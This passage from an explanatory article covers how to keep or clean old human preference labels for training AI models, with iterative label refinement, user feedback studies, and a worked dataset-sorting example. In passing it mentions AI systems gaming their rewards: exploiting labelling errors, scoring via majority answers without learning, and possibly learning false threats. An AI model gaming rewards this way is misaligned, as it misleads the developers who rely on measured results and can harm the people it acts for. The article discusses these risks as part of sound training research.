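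When the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point was weak, the model exploited errors in the comparisons, but a strong penalty kept it from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes it had copied.

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the examples:

1. Split the examples in half and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the requests in the half it has not seen.
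3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace an example when the supervisor prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the set per round.
5. Train a fresh model on the edited set and repeat.

With this method, a wrong comparison leaves one bad example in the training set, and the new model doesn't inherit the previous model's errors. The method beat direct preference optimisation on maths, database queries and safe instruction-following when small models acted as supervisors. It also did better in a study with human supervisors, who had a minute or two to write each example and up to a minute for each comparison. In that study, one worker described a "random forest" as an unmapped wood, and another replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method.

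The results of the human study suggested that people's comparisons were still fairly reliable, so the evidence about badly outmatched supervisors comes from small models. Ye and colleagues also did not test RLHF with a separate reward model.

Raters can eventually become too weak to choose between the original examples and the model's replacements as well. Suppose that in each of 200 cases exactly one version is right, and that the model's version is right in 120. A rater who is right 70% of the time accepts 84 good replacements and 24 bad ones, a net gain of 60 correct examples. Accepting every replacement would gain only 40. If the model's version is right in 160 cases, the rater's choices gain 100, but accepting everything gains 120. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, replacing examples without any comparison made models worse, so the supervisors were still needed to compare versions.

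### Which human judgments don't expire

Some labels record what a person wants, and a better model can't make them wrong. For example, a patient might have to choose between a treatment that adds a few months of life and one that spares them pain. They may change their mind, and another patient may choose differently, but nobody else, including their doctor, is a better authority on the choice.

Many labels combine what the rater wants with a prediction about which answer will achieve it. For example, a tenant who wants a deposit back might pick an angry letter over a polite one that cites the law. The tenant knows best how much the money matters and how rude they are willing to be, but could easily be wrong about which letter will work. If a rater would change their choice after seeing how both answers turned out, the label was partly a prediction, and a model may come to predict better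 than the rater. A developer can test for this approximately by giving raters an expert's notes on the likely results and counting how many choices they reverse.

People also have information about their own situation that no model has been given, such as whether a program still crashes on their computer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much users' comments help. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by removing the condition that limited a database deletion to inactive accounts. Gemini 3 Flash then revised each answer with or without a simulated user's comment.

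The model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without it. Some gain was inevitable because the comment explained the fix, but telling the model only that something was wrong also raised the rate by 3.4 points. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, users' comments raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89%.

AI judges often failed to recognise when a revision had fixed an error. In cases with planted errors where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, a stronger Gemini model preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time, with ties counted as failures. The same judge had preferred the original answer to the corrupted one at least 96.6% of the time when the two differed in little else. Changes of style in the revisions probably made it less accurate.

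In the real conversations, the judge preferred the successful revision only 34% of the time, though this figure is much less certain because the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human annotator. A developer who lets an AI judge filter users' comments may still throw away the most useful ones. Some filtering is necessary, since only about half of the real comments applied to other users. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe.

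### Learning from results

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI should depend much less on human judgment. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, they divide recent AI history into three eras: simulation, which produced AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and experience. They date the era of experience from 2024, when DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after learning from a program that checks proofs.

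They object to preference data because raters judge an answer before anyone has tried it. If raters don't see the merit of a new idea, training can't reward it, however well it would have worked. They therefore argue that rewards should come from what happens when a system acts. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge leaves open AI's deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

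The success of self-play in Go and the gains from checked rewards in maths support this argument. It is weaker when results arrive late or capture only part of the aim. The tenant's landlord may take six weeks to reply, and a system rewarded only for recovered deposits might learn to make false threats, which someone has to rule out. Systems can also find shortcuts to good measured results. The agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' experiment found that the most common answer to each maths problem was often right, which let them score well without learning anything from the weak labels.

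Silver and Sutton want to keep asking people questions. They count a person's report that a cake tasted good as experience, but object to having the person judge the recipe instead. This fits the distinction between wanting an outcome and recognising it. A developer can apply this idea without accepting the rest of their argument, by asking users whether a letter worked, or whether they still like a plan a month later.

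### Sorting an old dataset

A store of old preference labels usually contains several of these cases, so a developer should sort it before deciding what to keep.

1. Sort the pairs by subject, by whether a computer can check them, and by whether they concern correctness or what people want. An AI model can do the first pass, and a person can check a few hundred.
2. Run every available automatic check and replace the old labels with the results.
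3. Take a random sample of the other correctness pairs in each subject. Have current experts relabel it without seeing the old choices. The experts must first pass a test with known answers.
4. Look for a pattern in the labels the experts reverse and drop all the pairs that fit it. If there is no pattern, give the whole subject less weight.
5. Show current users a sample of the pairs about taste and values. Keep these pairs unless users reverse the old labels more often than they disagree with each other.

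The figures in this example are invented. A developer has 10,000 pairs and relabels 200 from each subject that a computer can't check.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Result of the check | Decision | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and maths | 2,000 | Tests pick a winner in 1,700 | Use the tests' verdicts, drop the other 300 | 1,700 |
| Everyday facts | 2,000 | Experts reverse 18% | Keep | 2,000 |
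| Medicine | 1,500 | Experts reverse 34%, mostly where the rater chose a much longer answer | Drop the 500 pairs that fit this pattern | 1,000 |
| Law | 1,000 | Experts reverse 34%, with no pattern | Keep at half weight | 1,000 |
| Tone and style | 2,500 | Users reverse 21% and disagree with each other on 22% | Keep | 2,500 |
| Values and personal choices | 1,000 | Users reverse 24% and disagree with each other on 25%, but 150 pairs depend on a factual claim | Set those 150 aside for an expert | 850 |

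The developer keeps 9,050 pairs. The reversal rates need some interpretation, because experts make mistakes too. If the experts are right 90% of the time, the formula for agreement between independent raters gives the accuracy of the old labels as:

accuracy = (agreement with experts − 0.10) / 0.80

The 82% agreement on everyday facts implies that those labels are about 90% accurate, while the 66% agreement on law implies 70%. By the 2p − 1 rule, a 70% accurate label carries half as much signal as a 90% accurate one, so the law pairs get half weight.

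Medicine has the same overall reversal rate as law but needs different treatment. In 67 of the 200 sampled pairs, the rater had chosen a much longer answer, and experts reversed 47 of those choices. They reversed only 21 of the other 133. The old labels are therefore about 25% accurate when the rater chose a much longer answer and 93% accurate otherwise. Giving all the medical pairs half weight would have kept teaching the reward model to favour long answers and wasted much of the good data.

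The developer should then train one reward model on all the stored preference data and another on the cleaned data. Comparing the two on known-answer pairs from the newest model, and on a dataset that neither was trained on, will show whether the cleaning helped. The pairs left after cleaning are safer for training a reward model than for direct preference optimisation, because the current model may already write better answers than either one in a pair, as Amazon's translation model did.
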